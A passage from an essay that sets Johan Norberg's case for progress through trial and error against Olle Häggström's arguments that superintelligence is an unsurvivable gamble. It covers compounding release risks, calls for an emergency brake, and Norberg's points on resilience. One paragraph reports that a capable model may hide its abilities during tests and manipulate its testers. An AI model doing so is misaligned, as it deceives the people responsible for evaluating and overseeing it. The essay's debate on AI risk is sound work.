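### Failures that nobody survives

The weavers' losses were terrible, but Britain survived them and could learn from them. Norberg's case for trial and error depends on people surviving their failures, so that they can drop what didn't work.

He often praises arrangements that keep failures small. Ancient Greece had at least 1,000 city-states, so each could learn from the others' mistakes. Amsterdam's stock exchange let many investors take a small part of a risky voyage, which paid for more experiments. The one exception he celebrates is the Dutch invasion of England, which he calls "one last Hail Mary". He says that failure would have been the end of the Dutch. The invasion worked, but a history of successes naturally includes the gambles that succeeded.

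Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could be a gamble of this kind for everyone, though he was not replying to Norberg. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he argues that such machines are possible and may come fairly soon. Unless their developers solve the alignment problem, which means giving them goals that fit human values, they may pursue other goals at our expense. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he writes that a conflict with such machines "is one we would be unlikely to survive".

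Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. He also shows how small risks add up. Suppose each release of a powerful AI model has a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half after 35 releases.

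Häggström doubts that small trials will first reveal which very capable models are dangerous. Testers can't try every situation, a clever model may hide its abilities during a test, and a model that is good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. Trial and error would then fail where it is most useful, in letting people learn from a minor mistake before they make a serious one.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), he writes that catastrophe may be avoided if progress stalls, alignment proves easier than expected, or governments stop the race. He argues that people who oppose stopping the race are relying on one of the first two possibilities and should explain why they think it likely.

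Norberg argued to Follett that civilisation is now harder to destroy. When Rome and Baghdad fell, much of their knowledge disappeared and others had to rediscover it. Today people on every continent have access to the latest science and technology, so if the leading countries collapsed, others would carry on. He said we won't see the complete end of civilisation "unless we do something really bad".

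This is a strong argument about the kinds of collapse Norberg studies, where one region closes itself off or loses a war. It is much weaker for a danger that could reach every region at once, as Häggström thinks superintelligence could. Norberg's exception could include such a danger, but he did not say what he had in mind.

His warning about retreat is harder to dismiss. He told Follett that societies will lose what they have if they give up openness to protect it. Deciding not to build a technology also harms people if it would have cured diseases or prevented other disasters. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström thinks the present risk is well above 10 per cent, and that developers should have to show it is small before releasing a model.

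The Ming example is weak evidence of how much would be lost under Häggström's proposal, which is much narrower than a ban on foreign trade. In a talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (2025), he called for an emergency brake on the most powerful AI systems so that alignment research could catch up.

But Häggström also wants binding international agreements, which would remove a safeguard Norberg values. When the Ming turned inward, Europeans could keep experimenting, and China could eventually learn from them. If a worldwide ban were a mistake, no country would be free to show it. Häggström wants no country to have that freedom, because one that went ahead could endanger all the others.
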